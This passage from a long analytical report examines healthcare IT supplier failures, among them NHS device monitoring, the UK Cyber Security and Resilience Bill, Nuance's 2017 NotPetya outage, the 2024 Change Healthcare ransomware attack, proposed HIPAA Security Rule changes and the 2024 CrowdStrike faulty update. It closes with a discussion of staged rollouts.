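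The government responded by centralising. In January 2018 NHS Digital signed a deal with Microsoft for a service that detects threats on individual computers. WiredGov's *NHS Digital deal bolsters protection against cyber security threats* (2018) reports that the service was already running on over 30,000 machines. A national agreement for Windows 10 followed. Technology Record's *Department of Health agrees Windows 10 security deal with Microsoft* reports that the government also pledged £150 million over three years, partly to set up a national security operations centre. By 2019, NHS Digital was monitoring more than one million devices, about 73% of the total, for threats and unpatched weaknesses.

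The centre, which NHS England now runs, can monitor over 1.8 million devices through Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a health minister told Parliament in May 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS*, 2026). That is about 86% of the 2.1 million devices given in NHS England's undated podcast page, *Cyber threats are relentless, but so are we!*, but 72% of the 2.5 million given in Microsoft's *How the National Health Service Uses AI & Automation to Protect Millions*. The two totals may count different equipment, so a precise percentage would be misleading.

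The NHS has centralised the monitoring of vulnerabilities much more than their repair. NHS England still sends out an alert when it learns of a critical flaw, and each organisation still reports on its own security every year. But officials can now check whether many of the computers are vulnerable without waiting for a reply. This addresses the main failing of 2017 without giving one console the power to change every machine.

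It also creates a dependency that the NHS did not have in 2017. Microsoft makes the operating system, the monitoring software and much of the email and office software. According to NHS England's *Cyber Security Operations Centre*, the same centre uses Microsoft's tools to monitor devices, sign-ins and email for organisations that use NHSmail. IBM has a £7.08 million contract to provide round-the-clock services to the centre until April 2027 (Contracts Finder, 2025). If the monitoring service went down, ward computers would keep working, but the centre could lose sight of most of the NHS at once, making an attack harder to detect.

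A fault in the monitoring software itself could do more damage, because the software runs on the devices and one company supplies its updates. Such software can also usually cut a suspicious computer off from the network, which makes it partly a control plane. Isolation can stop an infected laptop from spreading a worm, but a mistake or a stolen account could isolate healthy laptops. The damage would depend on how many trusts' devices one account can reach, so the limits on administrators that CISA recommended for device management would make sense here too.

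Relying on one supplier for both the computers and the tools to investigate them can also hamper a response. Many trusts lost their email during the 2017 attack, and staff turned to WhatsApp on their own phones. A modern NHS trust needs a way to reach national officials that does not go through Microsoft. In June 2026 MPs voted on the broader issue of dependence on foreign technology, rejecting by 255 votes to 77 a clause that would have required the government to publish a strategy for it, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

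### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

That clause was an amendment to a bill that the government introduced in November 2025, partly in response to a criminal cyberattack in June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for London hospitals. Although the attack hit a single supplier, it disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations, over half as many as WannaCry. Digital Health's *Cyber Security Bill introduced to Parliament to help protect NHS* (2025) reports that the attack contributed to a patient's death.

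The existing 2018 rules on network security place duties on providers of essential services but not on most of their suppliers. The bill would extend them to data centre operators and to large and medium-sized managed service providers (companies that run IT for other organisations). It would also let regulators designate other companies as critical suppliers. Under the test in the UK government's factsheet *Designating critical suppliers*, updated in March 2026, the company must sell directly to a regulated organisation and rely on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be able to disrupt an essential, digital or managed service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically buy the service elsewhere and whether other rules already deal with the risk.

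The test does not depend on the company's size, so a small firm that every hospital relies on could be covered. An AI company could also be covered, whether it sells to a trust or through a regulated cloud company. But because of the word "directly", a software firm that sells only to a laboratory company like Synnovis would seem to fall outside the test, even if its failure stopped the laboratory. The government also intends to exclude public bodies, so NHS England's monitoring centre would probably not count as a critical supplier, however much the trusts rely on it.

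Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would then have to tell the customers it was likely to have affected. A hospital might therefore wait three days for official notice. WannaCry did most of its damage in England in an afternoon, so hospitals would still need faster warnings, although the reports could help with recovery.

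Like the rules for banks' critical suppliers, the main provisions try to make shared suppliers safer without limiting how many customers they have. A group of MPs proposed an amendment, debated by a Commons committee in February 2026, that would add a limit. It would bar a managed service provider from having so many customers in one sector that an incident could cause serious national disruption, and a provider already over the limit would have to shed customers. In the hospital example, the limit would reduce the 200 instead of the 1%. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records the shadow minister's concern that the amendment could interfere with customers' choice and make scarce security expertise harder to get.

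The amendment would also allow two providers to each stay under the limit while using the same remote management software, so one flaw could still reach all their customers. A limit on provider size would not have helped against WannaCry, since each trust ran its own computers. Such a limit makes sense against a takeover of one provider's control plane, but it does not replace prompt patching.

The bill was still before Parliament in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. In October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen, and left the details to later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). A Lords committee complained in November that the bill's scope was limited. Martin (2026) notes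 that the bill leaves out most of the public sector (*British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Ministers must still consult on the duties of critical suppliers and set them in regulations. ComplianceHub.wiki (2026), a compliance website, does not expect the law to have much practical effect until about 2028.

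## Nuance, 2017, and Change Healthcare, 2024: hosted services that hospitals lost

In June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, hospitals across the United States lost a transcription service when malware struck their supplier, Nuance Communications. Nuance sold speech recognition and medical transcription, one of the first AI services that hospitals used on a large scale. A doctor described an examination over the phone, and Nuance's software and transcribers turned the recording into a note for the patient's file. Much of this ran on Nuance's own computers, as a hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers today. In February 2024, hospitals similarly lost part of their billing when criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims from hospitals to insurers. In both cases, most customers' own computers kept working, but they could not send work to the supplier.

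### How NotPetya reached Nuance

The Russian military planted the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax-filing program, and firms that did business in Ukraine installed it. The malware then crossed company networks through the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them, with Windows' own remote administration tools, to get into computers that already had the patch, so one unpatched computer could expose the rest of the network.

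Malware hit Nuance at about 7 a.m. Eastern Time on 27 June. Nuance's *Letter to Healthcare Customers* (2017) described the damage and the company's response but did not explain how the malware had got in. A hospital system that later sued Nuance said the company's many acquisitions had produced a sprawling network that was hard to divide into separate parts. The scale of the damage is consistent with that claim, though it comes from Nuance's opponent in the lawsuit. *Judge Dismisses Heritage Valley Malware Lawsuit Against Nuance* (Winant, 2020) reported that the malware infected 14,800 of Nuance's servers and 26,000 of its workstations. Nuance had to replace about half of the servers and a third of the workstations.

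Nuance told customers that the makers of NotPetya, which looked like ransomware, had built in no way to control the data on infected machines. Paying a ransom would not have helped, so Nuance had to rebuild. It also shut down its global network and suspended its backups to stop the malware from spreading, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Nuance Update* (2017). On 28 June it advised doctors to stop using all its transcription platforms and switch to their backup plans, and said it did not know how long the outage would last (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nuance*).

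### What stopped and what kept working

Nuance's products came back at very different speeds, as the dates in Healthcare Innovation and Becker's Hospital Review show.

| Nuance product | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| eScription RH and Clinic 360 | Transcription, on a cloud platform called Emdat | All customers back by 3 July, after 6 days |
| eScription LH | Transcription, on the company's main platform | Platform back on 5 July; 75% of customers back by 28 July, after 31 days |
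| Critical Test Results Management | Passing on urgent radiology findings | All customers back on 16 July, after 19 days |
| iChart and BeyondText | Transcription, on older platforms | Nuance offered some customers cloud-based replacements |
| Dragon Medical One | Turning speech into text as the doctor talks | Unaffected |
| PowerScribe | Radiology reports | Unaffected |

Dragon Medical One was also a cloud service, so being hosted by Nuance did not by itself determine whether a product failed. The most likely explanation is that the surviving products ran on infrastructure that the malware and the shutdown did not affect. Nuance's separate platforms acted as fault containers, perhaps more by accident than by design.

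The outage of Critical Test Results Management was probably the most dangerous for patients, because a scan showing a bleed needs a doctor's attention within minutes, while a late note is usually a nuisance. Radiologists could still phone doctors if they knew the system was down.

Nuance's healthcare products were in 86% of US hospitals, according to a company fact sheet. That figure includes products that kept working, so it is a poor measure of how many hospitals lost dictation. The hospitals that lost it found different substitutes. Health Data Management's *Nuance struggling to recover after Petya cyber attack* reported that the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, with 25 hospitals, used features of its medical records software. Michigan Medicine gave every doctor access to Dragon, handed out microphones, and got its phone dictation back on 18 July, according to the University of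 Michigan's *Teams respond swiftly to malware attack on vendor* (2017).

Salem Health returned to normal on 7 July. It had paused its reminders to doctors with overdue notes for three weeks and warned staff about duplicates, because some doctors had typed or redictated reports that were also in Nuance's queue (Harris, 2017, *Dictation transcription back to normal after cyber attack*). A hospital that finds a workaround still has to merge the new records with the originals later.

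Nuance's *10-Q* (2018), a quarterly report to investors, estimates that the company lost about $68.0 million in revenue in the financial year to September 2017, including money set aside for refunds. Extra costs, including repairs, came to about $24.0 million. Fierce Healthcare's *NotPetya cyberattack cost Nuance $53M in Q4* reports that $53 million of the lost revenue fell in the July to September quarter. These figures cover only the supplier's losses, so they leave out the hours that doctors spent typing.

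A year later, the volume of text going through Nuance's hosted healthcare services was down 31%. Nuance blamed the attack in part, but hospitals had already been replacing transcription with newer tools. The estimated three-year value of its hosted contracts still rose by 1%, helped by the cloud version of Dragon. Some customers who left Nuance's transcription service had evidently moved to another Nuance product. Michigan Medicine encouraged its doctors to use Dragon as their main way of dictating, which protected it against another failure of the transcription platform but left it dependent on Nuance.

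### Two hospitals that the malware reached

Some customers lost much more than dictation. Heritage Valley Health System, based in Sewickley, Pennsylvania, was linked to Nuance's network by a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. NotPetya spread through Heritage Valley's entire system. Laboratories and X-ray machines went down, staff repeated blood tests for patients awaiting surgery, and the hospital sent some patients elsewhere, according to the lawsuit described in Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance*. Heritage Valley said that forensic evidence from two independent sources showed the malware had arrived through the VPN.

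If that is right, the danger came more from the connection between the networks than from the hosted service. Dictation only requires sending a recording and receiving a note, but a permanent link between two networks can also let a worm spread. A hospital that queries a hosted AI model through ordinary web requests does not give the provider a route into its own machines, but it would if it let the provider keep a permanent connection for maintenance.

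Heritage Valley sued Nuance in 2019 for negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania granted Nuance's motion to dismiss in *Heritage Valley Health v. Nuance Communications* on 13 August 2020. The hospital had signed its contract in 2003 with Dictaphone, which Nuance bought three years later. The judge found that the contract was with Dictaphone and that its terms protected both companies from this kind of liability. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so Heritage Valley could not amend its complaint.

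Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia did better at the same stage. It said that NotPetya had entered its network through a tunnel that Nuance kept always open, and that the hospital had lost about $6.8 million after insurance. Its contract was with Nuance itself. The contract excluded lost profits and lost use of data, capped damages at one year's fees, and excused either side for failures caused by war or terrorism. But it left Nuance liable for negligent damage to physical property on the hospital's premises.

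In *Princeton Community Hospital v. Nuance* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia held that destroyed computers could count as physical property and let the case proceed, leaving the cap and the war clause for later. Neither court decided whether the malware had come through Nuance's connection, because a judge ruling on such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A year's dictation fees are likely to be a small fraction of the cost of losing an entire network, so a hospital that buys a hosted service under this kind of cap bears nearly all of the risk.

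The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also reviewed Heritage Valley's own precautions, starting in October 2017 after press reports of the incident. It found signs that the hospital had not properly assessed its risks, planned for emergencies or limited access to its systems. Under HHS's *Heritage Valley Health System Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan*, the hospital paid $950,000 without admitting liability and accepted three years of supervision. The plan covers supplier contracts and access between systems, including network segmentation. The last signature is dated 20 February 2024, the day before ransomware locked Change Healthcare's systems.

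### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. As a clearinghouse, it takes claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies, checks them, and forwards them to the right insurer. It also checks patients' insurance cover and carries payments back to providers. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024), it handled 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records.

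UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, described the attack to Congress in May 2024. On 12 February, intruders used a stolen login to enter a portal that staff used to reach their desktops remotely. The portal did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password. UnitedHealth's policy required one on such systems, but the company had bought Change in 2022 and was still modernising it, and Witty could not say why this portal had been missed. The intruders spent nine days moving through Change's systems and copying data, then set off ransomware on 21 February.

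UnitedHealth responded by cutting Change's data centres off from everything else. Witty said this kept the malware from spreading to the rest of the company and beyond. If Heritage Valley and Princeton were right about Nuance, disconnecting may also have spared many hospitals an infection. But it stopped the service for everyone at once, including customers whose transactions the intruders had not touched. The ransomware had encrypted much of Change's own system, so some of the service would have failed anyway, and it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the disconnection caused. UnitedHealth was almost certainly right to disconnect, because late payments are much easier to fix than ransomware on thousands of hospital networks.

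Pharmacies noticed the outage first. Many could not check what a patient's insurance would pay, so some patients paid full price or left without their medicine. US military pharmacies worldwide switched to a manual procedure. Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not get paid for it or obtain the advance approval that insurers require for some treatments.

The American Hospital Association (2024), the main trade group for US hospitals, surveyed them on 9–12 March, nearly three weeks into the outage. Of the almost 1,000 hospitals that replied, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported some direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% said that patients had trouble getting care because of delays in approvals and similar checks. Cash flow suffered at 83% of the hospitals, and nearly 60% of those, or about half of all respondents, put the effect at $1 million a day or more.

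The sample may not be representative. The association represents almost 5,000 hospitals (Niasse, 2024, *Almost all US hospitals took financial hit from Change hack, AHA says*), so only about a fifth of that number replied. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to answer within four days, and the association was pressing for financial help at the time. But even if every hospital that didn't reply was unharmed, close to one in five would have been harmed. The true share was probably much higher, given how many claims Change carried.

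Most of the payments were delayed rather than lost. UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to hospitals and doctors by May. A supplier not owned by a large insurer could not have lent that much, and some of its customers might have missed payroll.

UnitedHealth said that pharmacies could submit claims again by 7 March, 15 days after the attack, and it began reconnecting the medical claims network on 18 March. Payments were still at about 86% of their earlier level when Witty testified on 1 May. The company did not list the clearinghouse as fully restored until November, about nine months after the attack.

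Restoring Change Healthcare's services could not undo the theft of its data. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million but could not be sure that every copy was gone. In January 2025 it estimated that the theft affected about 190 million people, more than half of the US population. Nuance, by contrast, found no sign that NotPetya had copied or exposed any patient's information, so it classed the event as a security incident and not a breach under US health privacy law, even though doctors had lost the service for weeks.

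### How fast customers could switch

Switching supplier helps most early in an outage, when customers know least about how long it will last. A hospital that began a four-week move to another transcription company on 28 June 2017 would have finished just as three-quarters of eScription LH customers were back. Recovery also takes longer than the supplier's announcements suggest, because each customer has to decide when to reconnect. Becker's Hospital Review noted that some Nuance customers had not yet gone back to products that Nuance had restored.

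Dictation was fairly easy to replace for a few weeks. A doctor can type, or use speech recognition on a ward computer, without asking anyone outside the hospital. Nuance could also move customers between its platforms. In December 2017, when someone illegally opened reports on about 45,000 people on one of its transcription platforms, Nuance shut it down and moved that platform's customers to eScription.

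A clearinghouse is much harder to replace, because the new one needs working connections to the same insurers, many of which must register each hospital before accepting its claims through it. In the AHA's survey, 67% of hospitals found switching difficult or very difficult. Workarounds were only somewhat successful for 81% and unsuccessful for 11%. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*, 44% of the hospitals with cash-flow problems expected to keep losing revenue for two to four more months.

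A hospital could keep a second clearinghouse connected in advance, but if it can borrow, it has little financial reason to. Suppose an outage holds up $1 million a day for 30 days and the insurers then pay everything at once. The average payment arrives 15 days late, and borrowing $30 million for 15 days at 8% interest costs about $100,000. If such an outage has a 1% chance of happening each year, the standby connection saves about $1,000 a year in interest. Including staff time for workarounds raises the saving, but probably not enough to pay for a second contract. A hospital that cannot borrow might close a ward or go bankrupt, so it has a stronger reason to keep a second clearinghouse, but it is probably also less able to afford one.

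The same reasoning applies to the hosted AI models that many hospitals now use to draft notes. A hospital could switch quickly if staff can still type notes themselves, but it could take longer if the model also files claims or connects to other companies' systems.

### The HIPAA Security Rule proposal

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers both companies. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, and suppliers that handle patient data for them, to protect electronic health information. The rule labels some safeguards "addressable", which lets an organisation adopt an alternative if it records a good reason.

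In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, HHS proposed to remove most of that flexibility. The proposal would require a second login factor, encryption, networks divided into separate parts, and written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. Suppliers would have to tell their customers within 24 hours of starting an emergency plan. HHS was responding to a sharp rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people, according to *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026).

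Some of these requirements match the two cases closely. A second login factor would probably have stopped the intruders who entered Change with a stolen password, but UnitedHealth already required one and failed to enforce that policy in one place. Some NHS organisations likewise had not followed patching advice in 2017. The proposal would therefore help mostly by requiring yearly audits and written confirmation of suppliers' safeguards. Dividing its network might have protected Heritage Valley, though HHS was able to pursue the hospital over access controls under the existing rule.

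The 72-hour target is the most ambitious part. Nuance's quickest recovery took six days, and Change needed 15 days for pharmacy claims. A company could write procedures that promise 72 hours and still miss the target by weeks. The requirement would still push suppliers to rehearse a full rebuild and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, but it would not reduce the number of hospitals that depend on one clearinghouse.

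Cost was the main objection. HHS estimated about $9 billion in the first year, and in February 2025 a group that included the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospital technology chiefs, asked the Trump administration to withdraw the proposal. The objection has some merit for a small rural hospital that would have to pay for audits and new equipment from a tight budget, but much less for a company the size of UnitedHealth. Adding a second login factor is cheap for almost everyone.

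The EHR Association, which represents companies that make health record software, had a narrower complaint. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that organisations would have to meet requirements that nobody has defined. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow current authoritative recommendations, but it does not name the standards or the authorities. Open wording lets a rule keep up as encryption methods change, which a fixed list would not. HHS could answer the complaint by publishing a list of accepted standards and updating it without a new rule.

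HHS had planned to finalise the proposal in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified it from the final-rule stage to a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, treats the new date as a projection that HHS could change again. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) leaves open the possibility that some version will still go ahead.

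A long delay does not mean that HHS has dropped a rule. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that an earlier set of HIPAA changes took from July 2010 to January 2013, about as long as this proposal would take if HHS met its new date. However, a single administration proposed and finished those changes. HHS proposed a separate set of privacy changes in January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, and left them dormant under President Biden. It published the final rule on 19 November 2026, according to Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*. That rule makes it easier for patients to get their records and for hospitals to share them, but it does not change the Security Rule.

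The FBI received reports of 460 ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, more than on any other critical sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Until HHS finishes the new rule, encryption of stored patient data remains one of the safeguards that hospitals and their suppliers may replace with something else.

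## CrowdStrike, 2024: a faulty update sent to every machine

Malware and intruders caused the failures at Nuance and Change Healthcare, but in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused a larger one by mistake. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers to detect and block attacks. CrowdStrike updates the program on each computer, which it calls a sensor, from its own cloud service, so its customers share a control plane. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July it sent out a faulty configuration file, and Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

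Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage disrupted banks, emergency services and hospitals. Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, estimates that Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion.

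### How one file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain program code and the AI models that run on the computer, and customers choose when to install them. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour, and the sensor checks activity on the computer against them. The 19 July update was one of these rule files and did not involve the AI models.

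In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this rule type had 21 fields, and a rule could specify a pattern for each. But the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with the patterns, so a rule that used the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of the list, into memory that held other data or none.

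For nearly five months, no rule checked the 21st field. CrowdStrike released one rule of the new type in March and three in April, all with a wildcard in that field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look up the value. The rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules, but it used the definition with 21 fields and passed them. CrowdStrike trusted this check and the success of the earlier rules, and did not run the new ones on a real sensor before release. The next time Windows notified a sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist.

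An ordinary program that has this error usually closes. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer. Falcon's kernel driver also loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that starts early, and the faulty file stayed on the disk, so a computer could crash again each time it restarted.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent rule files to all customers at once, because it regarded them as configuration data and needed them to keep up with attackers. A hospital that had stayed two versions behind still received the faulty file, and its computers could crash if they ran version 7.11 or later.

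### Minutes to spread, days to repair

CrowdStrike could withdraw the file from its own service in one step, but this protected only computers that had not yet downloaded it. Computers switched off during the 78 minutes the file was available were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines. A crashed computer had to start up and reach the network before it could download the correction, and some crashed again before they could do so.

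Those computers had to be repaired by hand, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Someone had to start each machine in Safe Mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, or in its recovery environment, then delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need that machine's recovery key. Microsoft observed that virtual machines and cloud systems were among the quickest to recover. This is probably because an administrator can repair a virtual machine's disk remotely.

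ECU Health, a system of nine hospitals in North Carolina, published a detailed account of its recovery. It has about 14,500 devices and recorded 8,647 crashes on 19 July. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) equates this to about 60% of the devices. The first reports of crashes came at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, so nobody at the hospitals could have limited the spread.

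Most of the workstations recovered after a restart. At 8:20 a.m. ECU Health told staff to restart crashed machines twice, presumably because some would stay up just long enough to fetch the corrected file. Only 729 devices, about 8% of those that crashed, needed a technician, so the repair was not entirely manual, as it is commonly described to have been. The account also mentions about 250 machines that staff had to restore from a standard copy of their software.

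Visiting even 8% of the machines is a lot of work. At 15 minutes each, an invented but plausible figure, 729 repairs would take about 182 hours of staff time, or under five hours for forty people. If all 8,647 machines had needed a visit, the same forty people would have needed 54 hours without a break. Travel would take longer still for ECU Health, whose hospitals and clinics serve 29 counties.

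The health record system stayed up throughout. About a third of the servers that deliver it and other applications crashed, but restarting them removed the faulty file because they load a fresh copy of their software at every restart. The crash also came at night, when few people were using the system and many of its servers were idle. Nurses could use recently issued mobile phones to give medication when the nearest workstation was down. ECU Health recovered most of its devices within 24 hours and closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the first crashes.

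CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July the number of its customers' Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the outage was effectively over. CrowdStrike had stopped the spread in 78 minutes, but repairs took up to ten days.

### Scanning hospitals from outside

No US agency monitors whether hospitals' computer systems are working. A team at the University of California San Diego had built a system to detect ransomware attacks on hospitals by checking their internet services from outside, and it was running when CrowdStrike sent the file. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses the system's data from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after.

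The researchers studied only hospitals that used Epic's health record software and had at least one public connection through which other programs could request records. Every three hours, they tried to contact each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many replied. They classed a hospital as disrupted if that number differed from its usual level by at least two standard deviations, a measure of ordinary variation. Separately, they contacted the record connections every two and a half hours and noted any that did not respond.

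Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption. The disruption appeared only in the address scans at 460, only in the record connections at 206, and in both at 93. Record connection failures rose from an average of six a day before the outage to 128 on 19 July, then fell to about ten.

Four of the researchers then tried to identify the purpose of each of the 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They visited web addresses, searched for identifying text and read the code of login pages.

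| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | Fetal monitoring, viewing scans, staff access to patient records |
| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff rotas, billing, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant to care or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, test systems, alumni websites |

The researchers report that 321 services (58.1%) recovered within six hours and 43 (7.8%) were down for more than 48 hours. These percentages do not fit a total of 1,098 services, but they do fit the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, so they probably describe hospitals. The median outage for the record connections was 5.1 hours. All these times are approximate because the researchers checked only every few hours.

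CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports the company's objection that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, had Falcon installed or had actually gone down. Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* reports its further complaint that they had not accounted for an outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud at about the same time. These criticisms are reasonable, although the company had an obvious interest in a lower number. Microsoft confirmed that the Azure outage was separate, so it could have caused some of the failures that the study associates with CrowdStrike.

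The address scans can also produce false alarms. If replies follow a bell curve, a hospital's count will fall at least two standard deviations below normal by chance in about one scan in 44, which would mean about 50 false alarms per round across 2,232 hospitals. The study's main text compares 19 July with ordinary days only for the record connections, so it is hard to tell how many of the 460 hospitals would have shown up on any other Friday. The 299 hospitals with failed record connections are stronger evidence, because such failures were about 20 times more common than usual that day.

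The study probably missed some disruption as well. It left out hospitals without Epic, and its method works poorly on cloud services and systems behind firewalls. It also could not detect crashed computers on the wards. A scan might have found ECU Health's record system working normally while more than half of the devices that staff used to open it had crashed. Conversely, a hospital could lose its outside connection while its doctors kept using the records inside. The 34% therefore does not measure the share of US hospitals where care suffered.

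### What is known about harm to patients

The scans could not show whether a doctor missed a test result or a patient waited too long. Hospitals cancelled some elective surgery during the outage, but the effects varied widely, as the American Hospital Association noted that day in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). Dennis and colleagues warn that crashed workstations could have delayed care at ECU Health, but do not report any harm to patients.

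There is much more evidence about deliberate attacks. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found 132 distinct harms to patients. It added 184 from Reddit posts, for a total of 316. Three of its authors also worked on the hospital scanning study.

The review identifies two groups at particular risk. The first is people with emergencies such as strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries, for whom minutes matter. The second is people who depend on digital systems for continuing treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it, such as patients with diabetes or cancer. One study in the review estimated that deaths among hospital patients rose by 34% to 38% during ransomware downtime, and that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 69 to 76 patients on Medicare, the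 US public insurance programme for older people.

Another study found that patient outcomes also worsened at hospitals near one that was attacked. Among patients treated at these nearby hospitals after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One local episode is a weak basis for a general estimate, but it supports the earlier assumption that harm grows faster than the number of hospitals down.

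The review lists 316 harms, but its evidence cannot show how often they happen. Most of the studies are qualitative, and the researchers did not confirm the Reddit accounts with hospitals. On the other hand, staff often report mistakes through the same computers that an attack disables, so many harms go unrecorded. One of the more rigorous studies found no difference in deaths, length of stay or patient numbers between years with and without a ransomware attack. The reviewers suggest that such measures are too coarse to detect the harm. An annual average could hide a few bad weeks, but the study would also have found no difference if the harm were small.

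These findings apply only partly to a faulty update. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days of downtime when an attack forces a hospital onto manual procedures, whereas the median for the record connections on 19 July was about five hours. Attackers may also steal or destroy data, while CrowdStrike's file left the data on the disk intact. A few hours without computers could still delay treatment for a stroke or hide a drug allergy, but is much less likely to interrupt radiotherapy for long enough to let a tumour regrow, which is one of the dangers in the review. However, an attack usually begins at one organisation, whereas the update hit hundreds of hospitals on the same night, so fewer neighbouring hospitals could help.

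### What a 1% first stage would have changed

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so if the first stage had lasted that long, the other 99% would not have received it. ECU Health could have expected about 86 crashes instead of 8,647, and about seven technician visits instead of 729.

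The 1% in the first stage has to be spread across customers. If CrowdStrike had chosen whole organisations, those 85,000 computers could have included every device at nearly six health systems the size of ECU Health. It would also be sensible to test on a few of the company's own computers before sending anything to customers. A single test machine would probably have revealed this fault, since the new rule could crash any sensor that used it.

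Rarer faults are harder to catch. If an update crashed one computer in 10,000, the first stage would produce about eight or nine extra crashes. But if one computer in 1,000 crashes during the same period anyway, CrowdStrike would have to detect them on top of 85 ordinary crashes, a number that normally varies by about nine. The fault could easily pass unnoticed and go on to crash 850 computers.

A staged rollout also misses faults that nothing triggers during the early stages. Version 7.11 of the sensor contained the error but went through the full process in February because no rule used the 21st field. Faults that take time to appear can also get through, as happened when OpenAI changed its own systems in December 2024.

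Security updates are hard to delay because machines remain exposed to attack in the meantime. Some of the NHS trusts hit by WannaCry in 2017 had not installed a patch that had been available for two months. A rule file helps the sensor recognise an attack but, unlike a patch, does not repair the flaw. It can also become less useful with each hour of delay.

The delay is worthwhile if p is greater than r × t × c, where p is the chance that an update crashes the computers that install it, t is the number of hours that the first stage lasts, r is the hourly chance that an attacker takes over a computer that the update would have protected, and c is the harm from a takeover, measured in crashes. On average, for each computer that waits, the delay prevents p crashes and adds harm equivalent to r × t × c crashes.

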